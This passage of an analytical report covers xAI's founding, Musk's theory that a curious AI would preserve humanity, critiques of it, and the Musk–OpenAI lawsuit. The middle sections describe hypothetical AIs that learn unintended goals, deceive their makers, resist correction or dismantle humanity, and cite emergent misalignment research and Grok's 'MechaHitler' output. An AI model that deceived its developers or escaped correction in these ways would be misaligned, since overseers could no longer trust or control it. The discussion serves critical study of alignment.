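He had also complained that OpenAI was "voracious for profit", yet he set up xAI as a for-profit company. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy emphasized this in her closing argument, saying that if Musk really believed AGI belonged in an open-source nonprofit, he would have founded one, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Musk told the jury that he only objected to turning a charity into a business. But when Savitt asked whether running an AI company for profit was a safety risk, Musk agreed that it created some risk and that xAI had the same problem,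 Bloomberg reported. His distinction may matter in charity law, but it matters much less for safety, because a company's past as a charity doesn't make its AI more dangerous.

Musk had an unusual suggestion about concentrated power. Asked on 14 July whether the public should help make decisions if xAI built human-level AI, he said that anyone who wanted a vote in the company's future should have one, perhaps for a ten-dollar fee to prove they were human. He called this the best thing he could think of "right now", so it was hardly a commitment, but it went well beyond anything he had offered Brockman and Sutskever in 2017.

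The case for a third competitor also depends on what that competitor can achieve. Musk testified in 2026 that xAI probably wouldn't be the first to reach AGI (The Verge, *Musk says xAI probably won’t be the first to get to AGI*). In August he reportedly told staff that it had "fallen behind" (Pearl, 2026, *Not ‘Used to Losing’*). Yet that month he also argued that his company had to build powerful AI before others did, for a reason Landymore could make no sense of (*Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, 2026). A company that expects to lose the race can still do some good if, as Musk said in 2023, competition "makes companies honest". But competition also makes companies hurry, an objection that OpenAI's safety staff raised with him at his farewell meeting in 2018.

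### What the recruits came for

Musk hired eleven co-founders, all men, most of whom had worked at Google or DeepMind. On 14 July each introduced himself and said what attracted him to xAI. According to the transcript on Readwise, their answers were mostly about science.

| Co-founder | Came from | What he hoped to do |
|---|---|---|
| Igor Babuschkin | DeepMind, OpenAI | Add to human understanding of the universe |
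| Manuel Kroiss | DeepMind | Build tools for research and share them with everybody |
| Christian Szegedy | Google | Make an AI as good at mathematics as any human |
| Tony Wu | Google | Solve the hardest problems in mathematics |
| Jimmy Ba | University of Toronto | Build general problem-solving machines |
| Toby Pohlen | DeepMind | Make products that bring AI's benefits to everyone |
| Kyle Kosic | OpenAI | Break up the monopoly on AI |
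| Greg Yang | Microsoft | Make something smarter than himself |
| Guodong Zhang | DeepMind | Understand how models behave, and see that AI turns out well for humanity |
| Zihang Dai | Google | Understand things that interest him |
| Ross Nordeen | Tesla, Twitter | Help answer the most fundamental questions in science |

Kosic was the only one who named a danger as his reason for coming. McBride and Metz (2023) quote him in *Elon Musk asks why there’s no ‘massive evidence of aliens’*: "The biggest danger of AI is monopolization by a couple of entities." Musk has long had the same worry about concentrated power. Zhang hoped that AI would be good for humanity, as nearly everybody in the field does. Later in the discussion, one of the team compared AI to a rocket, which engineers can't make safe unless they understand how it works. That view of safety is sensible, but it isn't unique to xAI.

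These introductions are weak evidence about motives, because Musk had just told the team to brag a little. Still, if a distinctive view of AI risk had drawn them to xAI, more of them would probably have mentioned it. The person who had such a view was Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI but was not one of its twelve founders. He directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with extinction and other catastrophes. That spring his centre had published a warning about AI that the heads of DeepMind and OpenAI also signed.

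All eleven co-founders had left by 28 March 2026, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026). Kosic, who had worried about monopoly, went back to OpenAI. Nordeen lost his access to the company's systems. Yang left because of his health, and Babuschkin left in August 2025 to start a venture capital firm, according to SentiSense's *All 11 xAI Founders Left, Elon Musk Rebuilds After Leadership Exodus*. Babuschkin's departure had the most to do with safety, since he wrote in his farewell post that the new firm would support safety research.

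Wu and Ba left within a day of each other in February 2026. Outlook Business' *Elon Musk Loses Half of his xAI Founding Team* noted that neither gave a reason, but mentioned reports of tension over how well the models performed. Ba thanked Musk warmly, though people who leave with valuable shares have good reason to be polite. He predicted that self-improving AI systems would "likely go live" within twelve months, and wrote that he wanted to "recalibrate my gradient on the big picture", according to The Decoder's *Half of xAI's co-founders have now left Elon Musk's AI startup* (2026). (A gradient shows developers in which direction to adjust a model.) His remarks may hint at unease about where AI was going, or he may just have wanted a rest.

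Musk gave speed as his explanation, telling the staff that week, "What matters is velocity and acceleration," according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026). In March he wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026).

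### The argument from curiosity

Musk also expected xAI to do better than its competitors because he had a theory about how to make AI safe. He first described it in April, in Fox News' *Elon Musk sits down exclusively with Tucker Carlson*, where he said that an AI that cares about understanding the universe "is unlikely to annihilate humans ...". In July he said more generally that "to a superintelligence, humanity is much more interesting than not humanity" (Fortune, 2023). He doesn't seem to have used this argument in the OpenAI emails of 2015 to 2018, so it can't be what divided the founders then. But by 2023 it set his approach to preventing a catastrophe apart from OpenAI's.

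With the missing steps filled in, the argument runs:

1. xAI can build an AI that wants above all to understand the universe.
2. Such an AI will be curious about whatever is most interesting.
3. Humanity is more interesting than its absence.
4. A curious AI looks after what interests it.
5. Therefore the AI will preserve humanity.

Musk talked mostly about humanity being interesting. He said we are more interesting than all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system together, and that Mars, though he is a great fan of it, is much less interesting than an Earth with people on it. Most people would agree, but he assumed the first and fourth steps, which are much harder to defend.

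Scott Alexander, whose 2015 essay on openness Musk had forwarded to his co-founders, replied within days in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). He felt "deep affection" for the plan and shared Musk's dislike of programming one group's morality into a machine. But he thought the plan wouldn't work, and would be bad if it did.

### What a curious machine might do with people

Alexander objects that many scientists are curious about fruit flies and "this rarely ends well for the fruit flies". An AI could be curious about people without caring how their lives go. It might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. It might also learn what it wanted to know about human happiness and then move on. Alexander mentions scientists who built colonies of very contented rats, found out what happened,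 and went back to measuring how long rats swim before they drown.

According to The Decoder, Musk said that humans respect chimpanzees and wouldn't exterminate them, and that an AI would treat us similarly. This gives some support to the idea that a clever species may spare a less clever one. But people have destroyed much of the chimpanzees' forest and kept them in laboratories for medical research, partly because their similarity to us made them interesting to study. Most of us would think something had gone terribly wrong if an AI treated humans the way humans have treated chimpanzees. Musk sometimes seemed to see this himself. In 2023 the talent agent Ari Emanuel recalled Musk asking him, "Ari, do you have dogs?" and explaining that to an AI, Emanuel would be the dog.

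Musk's argument also compares humanity only with its absence, but an AI that can rearrange matter has more choices than a living Earth and a dead one. Suppose it scores each option by how much it expects to learn, and gives humanity 100 points and a lifeless Earth 1. Musk is then right that we are far more interesting than our absence. But if the AI could use the same energy and materials to run a thousand simulated civilisations worth 20 points each, it would get 20,000 points by replacing us. The argument works only if humanity is the most interesting thing that anyone could make out of the Earth, and nobody has given a reason to believe that. Alexander expects such a superintelligence to scan everybody, discard the originals, run simulations until it gets bored, and eventually take the Earth apart to build a very large particle accelerator.

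Musk could reply that people are irreplaceable evidence. On 14 July he discussed why nobody has found any sign of aliens and concluded that consciousness may be extremely rare, perhaps unique in this part of the galaxy. A scientist with the only known specimen doesn't destroy it, because she can't predict what she will want to ask about it later. This is the best defence of Musk's theory, and it gives a curious AI a reason not to destroy humanity hastily. But it is only a reason to keep some humans, and a few thousand in captivity might be enough. It also gets weaker as the AI learns, because each year of watching people would teach it less than the last.

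Musk uses "truth-seeking" for three different qualities. An honest AI doesn't say things it believes to be false, an accurate AI has few false beliefs, and a curious AI wants to find out more. Only curiosity gives the AI any reason to keep people around, because honesty and accuracy are compatible with any goal. A poisoner needs accurate knowledge of chemistry, for example, and an AI could be honest about a plan to dismantle the Earth.

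If a rule were added that the AI must not harm people while it learns, their safety would depend on that rule rather than on truth-seeking, and whoever wrote it would have to decide what counts as harm. Musk had wanted to avoid that by not programming morality at all.

A more philosophical defence would be that a good enough truth-seeker will discover moral truths along with physical ones. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten conjectured that people from every period of history would mostly come to share the same values if each became the person they would ideally like to be. If so, an AI might reason its way to those values too. But the conjecture is about humans, who start out with some concern for one another. An AI could know what people would value on reflection without being motivated to act on it.

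### Nobody knows how to build it

Even if the theory is right and a maximally curious AI would treat people well, somebody would still have to make one. Developers train an AI by rewarding some behaviour and discouraging the rest. Many goals can produce the same rewarded behaviour, so the developers can't tell for certain which goal the AI has acquired.

Alexander imagines that xAI rewards an AI whenever it acts curiously. The AI finds lost Mayan cities in the Guatemalan jungle, sends probes to Neptune's moons and passes every test. But it may have learned a different goal from the one xAI intended, and it would behave well only until it was powerful enough to do something else. It might want to be certain about the position of every atom in the solar system, which it could best achieve by emptying the solar system. It might be curious only about things that already exist, and forbid people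 to have children, who would complicate matters. Or it might equate interest with mathematical complexity, and prefer random noise to people because noise is more complex.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reach a similar conclusion. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everybody. In a supplement to the book, *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, they write that training an AI to seek truth would not make it care robustly about truth. Even if it did, they argue, the result would be lethal, because happy, healthy and free people are not an efficient means of producing truths. They add that Musk's plan had already misfired, since xAI's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler" after the company told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. The incident shows how poorly developers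 control their models, but it is a weak test of Musk's theory because Grok was neither superintelligent nor very curious.

Alexander acknowledges that other companies face the same difficulty, but he thinks curiosity makes it worse. Developers can practise making today's office assistants follow orders and correct their mistakes as they go, but it's not clear what practising with a maximally curious assistant would involve. Many researchers also hope to ask a slightly superhuman AI to help them align its successors, but a curious one might prefer to study something else, such as insects.

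He would prefer an AI that follows orders. Musk could then order it to be curious, and if it began to dissect people, he could tell it to stop. But if Musk makes curiosity its deepest motive, he can't count on it to obey. On the same evening that he explained his theory, Musk did call for an off switch in Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus. He said it must be built into the hardware so that no update from the internet could change it.

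The drawback of an obedient AI is that it serves whoever owns it. Musk feared Hassabis would have that power, and Brockman and Sutskever feared Musk would. Making the AI good in itself would avoid giving anybody that power, and Alexander gives Musk credit for not wanting to be a dictator. But Musk would still have chosen the AI's goal for everyone else, and could not change it if it turned out badly. Alexander would rather have many owners whose AIs follow different orders, with governments keeping some kind of balance. In 2015 he had criticised OpenAI's founders for relying on much the same hope.

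Which side a person takes depends on which danger they fear more. Musk's plan reduces the risk that one man controls the most powerful AI, but it gives up much of the ability to correct a mistake. That would be a fair trade if we could be confident that curiosity leads to kindness, but we have very little reason to think it does.

### Whose morality, and the Waluigi problem

Musk had two objections to teaching an AI morality directly. One was that somebody would have to decide whose morality to use. Alexander largely agrees, and adds that copying our present values into a powerful AI could end moral progress. If people had done this when most of them accepted slavery, the AI might have gone on defending slavery forever.

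The other was what Musk called the inversion problem, also known as the Waluigi effect, after Luigi's wicked counterpart in Nintendo's Mario games. The idea is that an AI that has learned exactly what good behaviour is has also learned how to be bad, so a small disturbance could flip it from one to the other. Musk thought truth was immune to this because physics is true and there is no "not physics" for the AI to turn to.

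Alexander doubted that the effect was common, because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT very hard against praising Nazis and he had never seen it flip. Later evidence gives Musk more support. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on examples of insecure computer code, and it started to give malicious advice on unrelated subjects and to say that AIs should enslave humans, though the examples contained nothing of the sort. But Alexander's other reply still seems right. If goals can flip, so can an AI's curiosity about the facts of physics, even though the facts stay the same. The result would be an AI that likes boring moon rocks and wants to get rid of cities because they are too interesting.

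### Teaching a machine to lie

Musk also claimed that "it is very dangerous to grow an AI and teach it to lie". His example was HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. As he tells the story, HAL has orders to take the crew to a monolith and not to tell them about it, and decides to satisfy both orders by killing them and delivering the bodies. Musk's claim doesn't depend on the film, which isn't evidence about real machines.

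Developers learn about a model partly by asking it questions. If training rewards the model for denying what it has concluded, they learn less from its answers, including those about its own plans. Yudkowsky and Soares, two of Musk's severest critics, share this worry. In *If Anyone Builds It*, they imagine a young AI that regularly tells its makers it will betray them when it grows up. The makers blame the alarmists whose writings it has read and train it to stop saying so, until they have "practically trained the AI to deceive them". This part of Musk's theory is more convincing than the part about curiosity, because it doesn't depend on what a superintelligence would find interesting.

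But it supports less than he wanted. He used it against "politically correct" chatbots, but much of what annoys people about them is that they hedge or refuse to answer. A doctor who declines to discuss politics with her patients isn't lying to them. Musk himself suggested that on matters of opinion, the AI should explain which answer follows from which beliefs, and that is also a kind of hedging.

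Musk wanted xAI to let its AI "say what it really believes is true", but a company can't reward a model for that directly because nobody can reliably see what it believes. The company can only reward the model for saying what the people who grade its answers think is true. If the graders are wrong or dislike a true answer, they teach the model to deceive them, which could happen at xAI as easily as at OpenAI.

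The team's most practical idea was to start with mathematics, where a computer can check a proof without relying on anyone's opinion, and then extend the method to "fuzzier areas". Starting with mathematics was sound, but no such check exists for arguments about immigration or gender, the subjects on which Musk most often accused other companies of dishonesty.

### From extinction to "woke" AI

Musk's political complaint about OpenAI came before his theory of AI safety. On 17 February 2023 he wrote "What we need is TruthGPT", in a post that gHacks' *Elon Musk's latest project* reproduced. He was then mainly objecting that OpenAI's chatbots were "too woke", according to The Decoder. He first claimed that a truth-seeking AI would spare humanity in April, and for a while he made both points together. On 14 July someone asked whether he had founded xAI because ChatGPT was giving the public false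 answers on subjects such as the number of genders. Musk replied that training an AI to be politically correct was a significant danger, then immediately brought up HAL. A summary that xAI reportedly posted, preserved in the forum thread *Elon Musk Announces xAI*, includes both the danger of political correctness and the claim that humanity is interesting.

Musk's emphasis changed. At a technology conference in May 2024, he warned that large companies might put political correctness before truth, and that September he called this a "major concern" (Perkins, 2024, *Musk Reiterates Concerns ‘Extremely Dangerous’ Approach to AI*). Perkins's article appeared on a conservative site that agreed with him. When Musk launched a new version of Grok in July 2025, he said that AI would "most likely" be good for humanity and that he would like to be there to see it even if it wasn't (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon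 Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*).

Someone who sincerely feared teaching machines to lie could make all these political statements, because he would see a biased chatbot as an early case of a deceptive one. But he would have to worry just as much about falsehoods that pleased his own side. Musk complained overwhelmingly about the left, while Grok looked up his opinions on controversial subjects until xAI instructed it not to.

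By 2026 he was also describing a different route to safety. Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Tells SpaceX Staff Grok Will Be Trained On Their Work* (2026) reports that in August he told SpaceX employees the company would train Grok on their work, and called them the AI's "parents". It describes this as part of a push for human-aligned AI. If an AI takes after the people it learns from, the choice of those people matters a great deal, and Musk had favoured curiosity in 2023 partly so that nobody would have to make that choice.

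Some of Musk's admirers now use "truth-seeking" in an almost entirely political sense. On 3 December 2026 the blogger Joe Huffman published a post titled *Speak of “Safety”, but Mean “Control”* (Huffman, 2026), with a long quotation that began with Musk's remark that AI should be "maximally truth-seeking". The writer he quoted praised Grok for settling political arguments on X, called politics "an empire of lies", and wanted developers to open their training data and methods so that the public could check them for deception.

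## What did Musk's lawsuit claim, and what part did AI risk play in it?

On 29 February 2024, seven months after he launched xAI, Musk sued Altman, Brockman and a group of OpenAI companies in San Francisco. *Complaint* (Musk, 2024) begins with the danger of AGI and turns to the contract later. His lawyers called AGI "perhaps the greatest existential threat we face today" and said it was especially dangerous in the hands of a closed, for-profit company such as Google.

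Musk's lawyers described a mostly economic danger. They argued that a machine that solved nearly every problem better than people would be more useful than people, and that AGI would make it nearly impossible for a clever newcomer to compete with Google, as one could still hope to do in 2014. Their main fear was concentrated power, which Musk had also stressed in his 2016 emails. They wrote very little about an AI pursuing goals its makers didn't intend. The focus on power suited the case, since a judge has more control over who owns a technology than over its goals.

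### An agreement nobody signed

Musk accused OpenAI of breaking a "Founding Agreement". He said that he, Altman and Brockman had agreed in 2015 that the laboratory would be a nonprofit developing AGI for humanity. He said they had also agreed that it would be open source unless safety weighed against it, and would not keep its technology secret for commercial reasons.

There was no signed contract, so Musk's lawyers pieced the agreement together from several documents, chiefly Altman's plan of June 2015, to which Musk had replied "Agree on all", and OpenAI's certificate of incorporation. According to the certificate, OpenAI "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". "Seek to" and "when applicable" give OpenAI a lot of discretion, and only Jonathan Levy, who filed the certificate, signed it. Its terms on money are much firmer. OpenAI's property is "irrevocably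 dedicated" to its charitable purposes, and none of its income may benefit a private person.

Musk's lawyers wrote that Brockman and others had suggested a for-profit company in 2017, and they quoted Musk's ultimatum that the others should leave or continue as a nonprofit. They left out that he had spent that summer negotiating for a majority of the company. OpenAI called the suit "frivolous" and "incoherent" in its reply, Fortune (2024) reported.

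Musk also dated the betrayal to 2023. His lawyers wrote in 2024 that OpenAI had set up its capped-profit company in 2019 to support the nonprofit's mission, as the founders had agreed. They raised little objection to the GPT-3 licence of 2020, because OpenAI had published a detailed paper on the model and Microsoft had no rights to AGI, though Musk had publicly called the licence the opposite of open at the time. The 2023 date made the claims look recent, which helps a plaintiff who faces a filing deadline.

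### Was GPT-4 already AGI?

Microsoft's licence covered only technology that fell short of AGI, and the nonprofit's board was to decide when OpenAI had reached it. If GPT-4, released in March 2023, was already AGI, Microsoft had no right to it and was putting something that belonged to humanity into its Office software. Musk therefore asked the court to declare that GPT-4 was AGI, and that Q*, a secret OpenAI project known only from news reports, was too.

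As evidence that GPT-4 was AGI, Musk cited its scores in the 90th percentile on the bar exam for lawyers and the 99th on a test of verbal reasoning for graduate students, and its 77 percent on an exam for wine waiters. Microsoft's researchers had also written that it could reasonably be seen as an "early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI. But an incomplete version of AGI is not yet AGI, which OpenAI defines as a system that does most valuable work better than people. Passing the bar exam is a small part of what a lawyer does, and GPT-4 could not have run a law office.

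Musk had a better argument about who would decide whether AGI had arrived. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board fired Altman because he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four days later he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. Microsoft had a good deal of leverage, because it supplied the computers and had paid only a fraction of the $10 billion it had promised. Musk's lawyers argued that Altman and Microsoft had picked the new directors, who would have every reason never to declare that AGI had arrived. They compared this to the song "Tomorrow" from the musical *Annie*, since AGI would always be a day away. They did not prove that Microsoft helped choose the board, but any board whose company relies on Microsoft's money has a conflict of interest when it decides whether Microsoft's rights have ended.

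Musk asked the court to order OpenAI to keep making its research and technology public, which is hard to reconcile with the danger he described. If GPT-4 was AGI, and AGI was the greatest threat to humanity, publishing it would have given it to the most careless people in the world, as Alexander had warned in 2015. Musk could answer that the founding agreement made an exception for safety and that OpenAI was keeping GPT-4 secret mainly to make money. But he didn't ask for safety tests, an outside inspector or a slower pace of development.

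The court never ruled on Musk's claims. He dropped the suit on 11 June 2024, the day before a hearing, but kept the right to refile it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk Chooses to Abandon Suit Against OpenAI, Sam Altman* (2024).

### From broken contract to fraud

Eight weeks later, on 5 August, Musk sued in federal court. His new *Complaint* (2024) had 15 counts, including fraud, racketeering and false advertising. In October, Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI's lawyers had written that the "carcass" of the founding agreement was now at the back of the document, "lowercased" and loaded with wilder accusations.

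A contract claim depends on what the parties agreed, while fraud also requires a promise that the speaker never meant to keep. Musk's lawyers therefore called OpenAI's charitable purpose "the hook for Altman's long con", and wrote that Altman had preyed on Musk's "humanitarian concern about the existential dangers" of AI. In February, AI risk had been a reason to stop OpenAI, but in August it mainly explained why Musk had believed Altman and given him money. For that purpose, the court needed to decide only whether Musk had thought AI was dangerous, not whether he was right.

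The question of whether GPT-4 was AGI moved to the fifteenth and last count, as a fallback in case the judge found Microsoft's licence valid.

In November Musk expanded the suit to 26 claims, adding Microsoft and Reid Hoffman as defendants and Shivon Zilis and xAI as plaintiffs. The suit now came openly from a competitor of OpenAI as well as a donor. Among other things, xAI alleged that OpenAI and Microsoft had told investors not to fund their rivals.

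### When does a gift become a trust?

None of the 15 counts in August's complaint was titled breach of charitable trust, the claim that mattered most in the end. Suppose a donor gives her local hospital $1 million. If she doesn't specify a use, the hospital can spend the money on any of its charitable purposes. If she gives it for the children's ward and the hospital accepts it on those terms, the hospital holds the money in trust for the ward and breaches that trust if it spends the money on a car park instead. If she gives it under a deed that returns the money to her family should the ward ever close, it is a conditional gift.

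In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), Gonzalez Rogers explained that when a gift could be either a trust or a conditional gift, California courts prefer to call it a trust. This affects who gets the money, because a broken condition can return it to the donor, while after a breach of trust it goes back to the charitable purpose.

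Musk therefore had to show that he donated for a specific purpose, that OpenAI accepted the money on those terms, and that it then used the money, or what it had built with the money, for something else. He had no gift agreement, only emails and later posts on X. Some of the emails he submitted, such as the one about DeepMind causing him mental stress, had little to do with the terms of a gift. The most useful emails were from September 2017, when Musk refused to keep funding a startup and Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

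Musk had made his large donations by May 2017, so Altman's reassurance that September can't have been a condition of them. Musk put his later gifts at about $3.5 million in 2018 and $3.48 million in 2019, so the reassurance could have persuaded him to give perhaps $7 million of his $44 million. For the rest, his evidence had to come from what the founders told one another in 2015 and 2016.

Unjust enrichment is a looser claim. The plaintiff must show that the defendant received a benefit and that keeping it would be unfair. The court can then base the award on what the defendant gained, even if that is far more than the plaintiff lost. This made the claim attractive to Musk, who had given $44 million to a company now worth hundreds of billions.

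OpenAI also argued that Musk had no right to sue. Traditionally, a donor can't go to court over how a charity uses a gift. The state attorney general does that for the public, partly so that charities don't have to answer to every disappointed donor. Supporters of donor lawsuits argue that attorneys general have many charities to watch and that the donor knows best what the charity promised. American law has been moving toward letting donors sue, and Gonzalez Rogers cited this trend when she allowed Musk to continue.

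### The tax argument

In November 2024 Musk asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped OpenAI from becoming a fully for-profit company during the case. Gonzalez Rogers refused on 4 March 2025. She called whether a trust existed a "toss-up", noting that Musk had himself considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit.

The judge was much more critical of his other requests. xAI's evidence of an investor boycott was three newspaper articles and some late statements from people in the industry, and xAI had raised more than $11 billion, some of it from OpenAI's own investors. Altman swore that OpenAI had only told certain investors they would lose access to its confidential information if they put money into a competitor and took an active part in it. Musk also complained that Hoffman and a Microsoft employee had sat on or observed OpenAI's board, but both had left before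 he sued over it. She threw out that claim and another about self-dealing by directors because Musk and Zilis were no longer members of OpenAI and had no other standing to bring them.

She was more encouraging about the charitable trust claim. She wrote that if a trust existed, the public would suffer "significant and irreparable harm" from a nonprofit using the public's money to turn itself into a business. Musk had made this argument in terms of taxes in his first complaint. Because donors can deduct their gifts, a rich founder who gives a dollar to his own charity gets roughly 50 cents back. If he can later move the charity's technology into a company, taxpayers have paid for about half of his startup. Musk's lawyers compared this to a basketball game in which the other team's baskets count double.

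The comparison fits OpenAI imperfectly, because the example requires the founder to end up owning part of the company, and Musk, the largest early donor, owned none of OpenAI. But the public would lose in either case. The judge found this argument more persuasive than anything Musk's side had written about AI, and it would apply equally to a charity that developed any other technology.

Gonzalez Rogers offered to hold an early trial on the trust claim in the autumn of 2025. Fortune (2025) explained that the case now depended on whether there was a trust. Joseph Grundfest, a retired Stanford law professor, told Local News Matters that the ruling was really a win for Musk. OpenAI had argued that Musk wanted its technology for himself. The judge seemed willing to believe that, according to the same report, but she treated it as separate from whether OpenAI was keeping to its charitable purpose.

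### The $97.4 billion bid

OpenAI gained new evidence for its view of Musk on 10 February 2025, six days after the injunction hearing, when his lawyer sent its board an investor group's offer to buy all of OpenAI's assets for $97.375 billion. Musk said OpenAI should return to being the open, safety-focused organisation it once was. Altman rejected the offer at once, and the board soon did too.

Musk asked the judge for an injunction to stop OpenAI from transferring any important assets to a business. OpenAI's lawyers argued that he apparently wanted an exception for himself. Musk's lawyers called his bid for OpenAI "entirely irrelevant". Judge Gonzalez Rogers didn't need to settle this, but she remarked that the bid undermined his claim of irreparable harm, presumably because naming a price suggests that money would make up for the loss.

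Musk's explanation for the bid was coherent. OpenAI needed to pay its nonprofit for giving up control, and the people setting the price would be on both sides of the deal. His lawyers said he would withdraw the bid if OpenAI stopped the conversion, and that otherwise the charity should get what an outside buyer would pay. A high public offer makes it hard for insiders to buy a charity's property cheaply, so the bid may have helped the nonprofit even if Musk never expected to win.

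But his explanation only addresses the price. If AGI is dangerous in a company run for profit, paying $97.4 billion for it doesn't remove the danger. And if the board had accepted the bid, a private group led by Musk would have controlled OpenAI's technology while he also ran xAI. Given his own fear of concentrated power, that would have been a worse result than leaving the two companies to compete.

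OpenAI countersued in April 2025, accusing Musk of using "bad-faith tactics" to slow it down for his own benefit and calling his bid a sham. The accusation is plausible, since the bid cost Musk little and made a competitor's restructuring more expensive and complicated. But his claim about the trust could still be legally right even if his motives were selfish.

### Why former employees wanted the nonprofit in charge

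Twelve former OpenAI employees with no claim to any of the money made the clearest case that nonprofit control protects safety. On 11 April 2025 they asked the judge to consider a brief that the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig had filed for them (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*). OpenAI was then planning to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation in which the nonprofit would own shares but no longer be in charge. The former employees wrote that giving up the "controlling role" would "fundamentally violate its mission", according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-OpenAI Staff Oppose Startup Overhaul in Musk Legal Fight* (2025). The Star's *Group of ex-OpenAI employees back Musk's lawsuit to halt OpenAI restructure* (2025) summarised their case as being that the nonprofit would lose its oversight of the business developing the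 AI.

Their best example was the promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead. If a careful competitor were a year from AGI and OpenAI were 18 months away, keeping the promise might cost OpenAI's shareholders hundreds of billions of dollars. A nonprofit board whose only duty is to humanity could still order the company to keep it. The directors of a public benefit corporation have to weigh the shareholders' interests too, and the shareholders can vote them out. The former employees concluded that OpenAI could "no longer credibly commit" to its promise, The Decoder reported. They expected shareholders to want the company to "race ahead to catch up, potentially cutting corners on safety to do so".

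This argument is about incentives, so it holds even if everyone at OpenAI means well. It also means the promise matters before anyone has to keep it, because competitors who believe OpenAI will stand aside have less reason to rush. If they think its shareholders won't allow that, they will hurry, and so will OpenAI.

The former employees also complained that OpenAI had used its nonprofit control to attract staff. In May 2023 Altman was still telling the US Senate that "the Nonprofit's principal beneficiary is humanity, not OpenAI investors", according to The Decoder. One of the twelve, Todor Markov, called Altman "a person of low integrity" and said he had lied to employees about how much he knew of OpenAI's practice of making departing staff sign lifelong promises not to criticise it. Markov had since gone to work for Anthropic, so he wasn't a neutral witness.

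PYMNTS's *Twelve Former Employees Back Musk in Court Fight Over OpenAI’s Structure* (2025) reported OpenAI's reply that its nonprofit would remain and its mission would stay the same. OpenAI added that Anthropic, where some of the twelve former employees now worked, was itself a public benefit corporation, as was xAI. This is a good argument against Musk, who had chosen that structure for his own laboratory, but a weaker one against the former employees. Neither Anthropic nor xAI had raised money and hired people on the basis of a charity's control, and a safeguard can still be useful when competitors lack it.

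A more serious objection is that the safeguard had already failed once. In November 2023 the nonprofit board had every formal power the former employees wanted to preserve. It fired the chief executive, and within days the staff and Microsoft forced it to take him back. If directors can't remove one man, they probably couldn't order a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars to drop out of the AI race. The former employees could reply that a weak check is better than none, and that people who want to resist the investors will need a legal right to invoke. I think they are right, but the episode is a reason to expect less safety from nonprofit control.

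The judge declined to accept the brief, finding that it made factual claims and didn't help with the legal questions before her. The best argument about AI safety in the dispute therefore never became part of the case. It had more success outside court. Less than two weeks after the brief, several of the people behind it joined Geoffrey Hinton and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell in an open letter against the conversion, Fortune reported. On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all.

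### The restructuring of October 2025

Musk's lawyer said the same day that the suit would continue, and OpenAI went ahead with a modified plan. In October 2025 its commercial arm became a public benefit corporation, owned about 26 percent by the nonprofit, 27 percent by Microsoft and 47 percent by employees and other investors. OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object. California's Rob Bonta had refused to join Musk's lawsuit that April, but he and Delaware's Kathy Jennings used their position to get several safety conditions.

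Under those terms, the nonprofit appoints and can remove the company's directors. On safety and security questions, the directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. The nonprofit's safety committee can require changes to a model or stop its release, and the committee's chair may not sit on the company's board.

This answers much of the former employees' objection, because shareholders can't vote out directors for being too careful. But apart from the committee's chair, the same people made up both boards at first, so they would in effect be supervising themselves. OpenAI had a year to meet a requirement for just two nonprofit directors who weren't on the company's board. Stopping an unsafe release is also easier than standing aside for a competitor. Even if a model passed every test, competition from OpenAI might still make other developers hurry.

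Financially, the deal was less favourable to the charity. Under the capped-profit structure, the nonprofit would have received nearly all of the profits if AGI had proved as valuable as OpenAI's founders expected. Now it has about a quarter of the company, with a right to more shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years. A donor could reasonably feel that OpenAI had given away most of what he paid for, even if the new safety rules were excellent.

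### What was left for trial, and for whom the money was

In May 2025, Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the claims of false advertising and breach of fiduciary duty but let the fraud and unjust enrichment claims continue. In January 2026 she refused OpenAI's request to end the case without a trial, because a jury could reasonably interpret evidence such as Brockman's journal in Musk's favour. By the time the trial opened in April, the fraud claims were also no longer part of the case, leaving claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, with Microsoft accused of helping in the breach.

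Musk's demand had meanwhile grown much larger. In January his expert witness, the economist C. Paul Wazzan, estimated that OpenAI had wrongly gained between $65.5 billion and $109.4 billion from Musk's contributions, and Microsoft between $13.3 billion and $25.1 billion. The two upper figures add up to about $134 billion. Many reports of the trial gave $150 billion instead, probably a later or rounder version of the same demand.

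Even the lower of those totals is about 3,000 times what Musk gave. Wazzan reached such figures by crediting Musk's early money and help with a share of OpenAI's later value, as if Musk had invested in a startup. But Musk had donated the money, without bargaining for shares as an investor would. Musk had made the same mistake in his 2022 text to Altman, when he described his donations as seed, A and B rounds.

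Musk changed his mind more than once about who should receive the money:

| Date | Main requests | Who would get the money |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Publish the research; declare GPT-4 to be AGI | Musk promised to give any damages to charity |
| August 2024 | Cancel Microsoft's licence; hand over the profits and assets traceable to his gifts | Musk |
| November 2024 | Stop the conversion and the alleged investor boycott | No payment at this stage, though xAI would have found it easier to raise funds |
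| April 2026 | Return the wrongful gains; remove Altman from the board | OpenAI's nonprofit |

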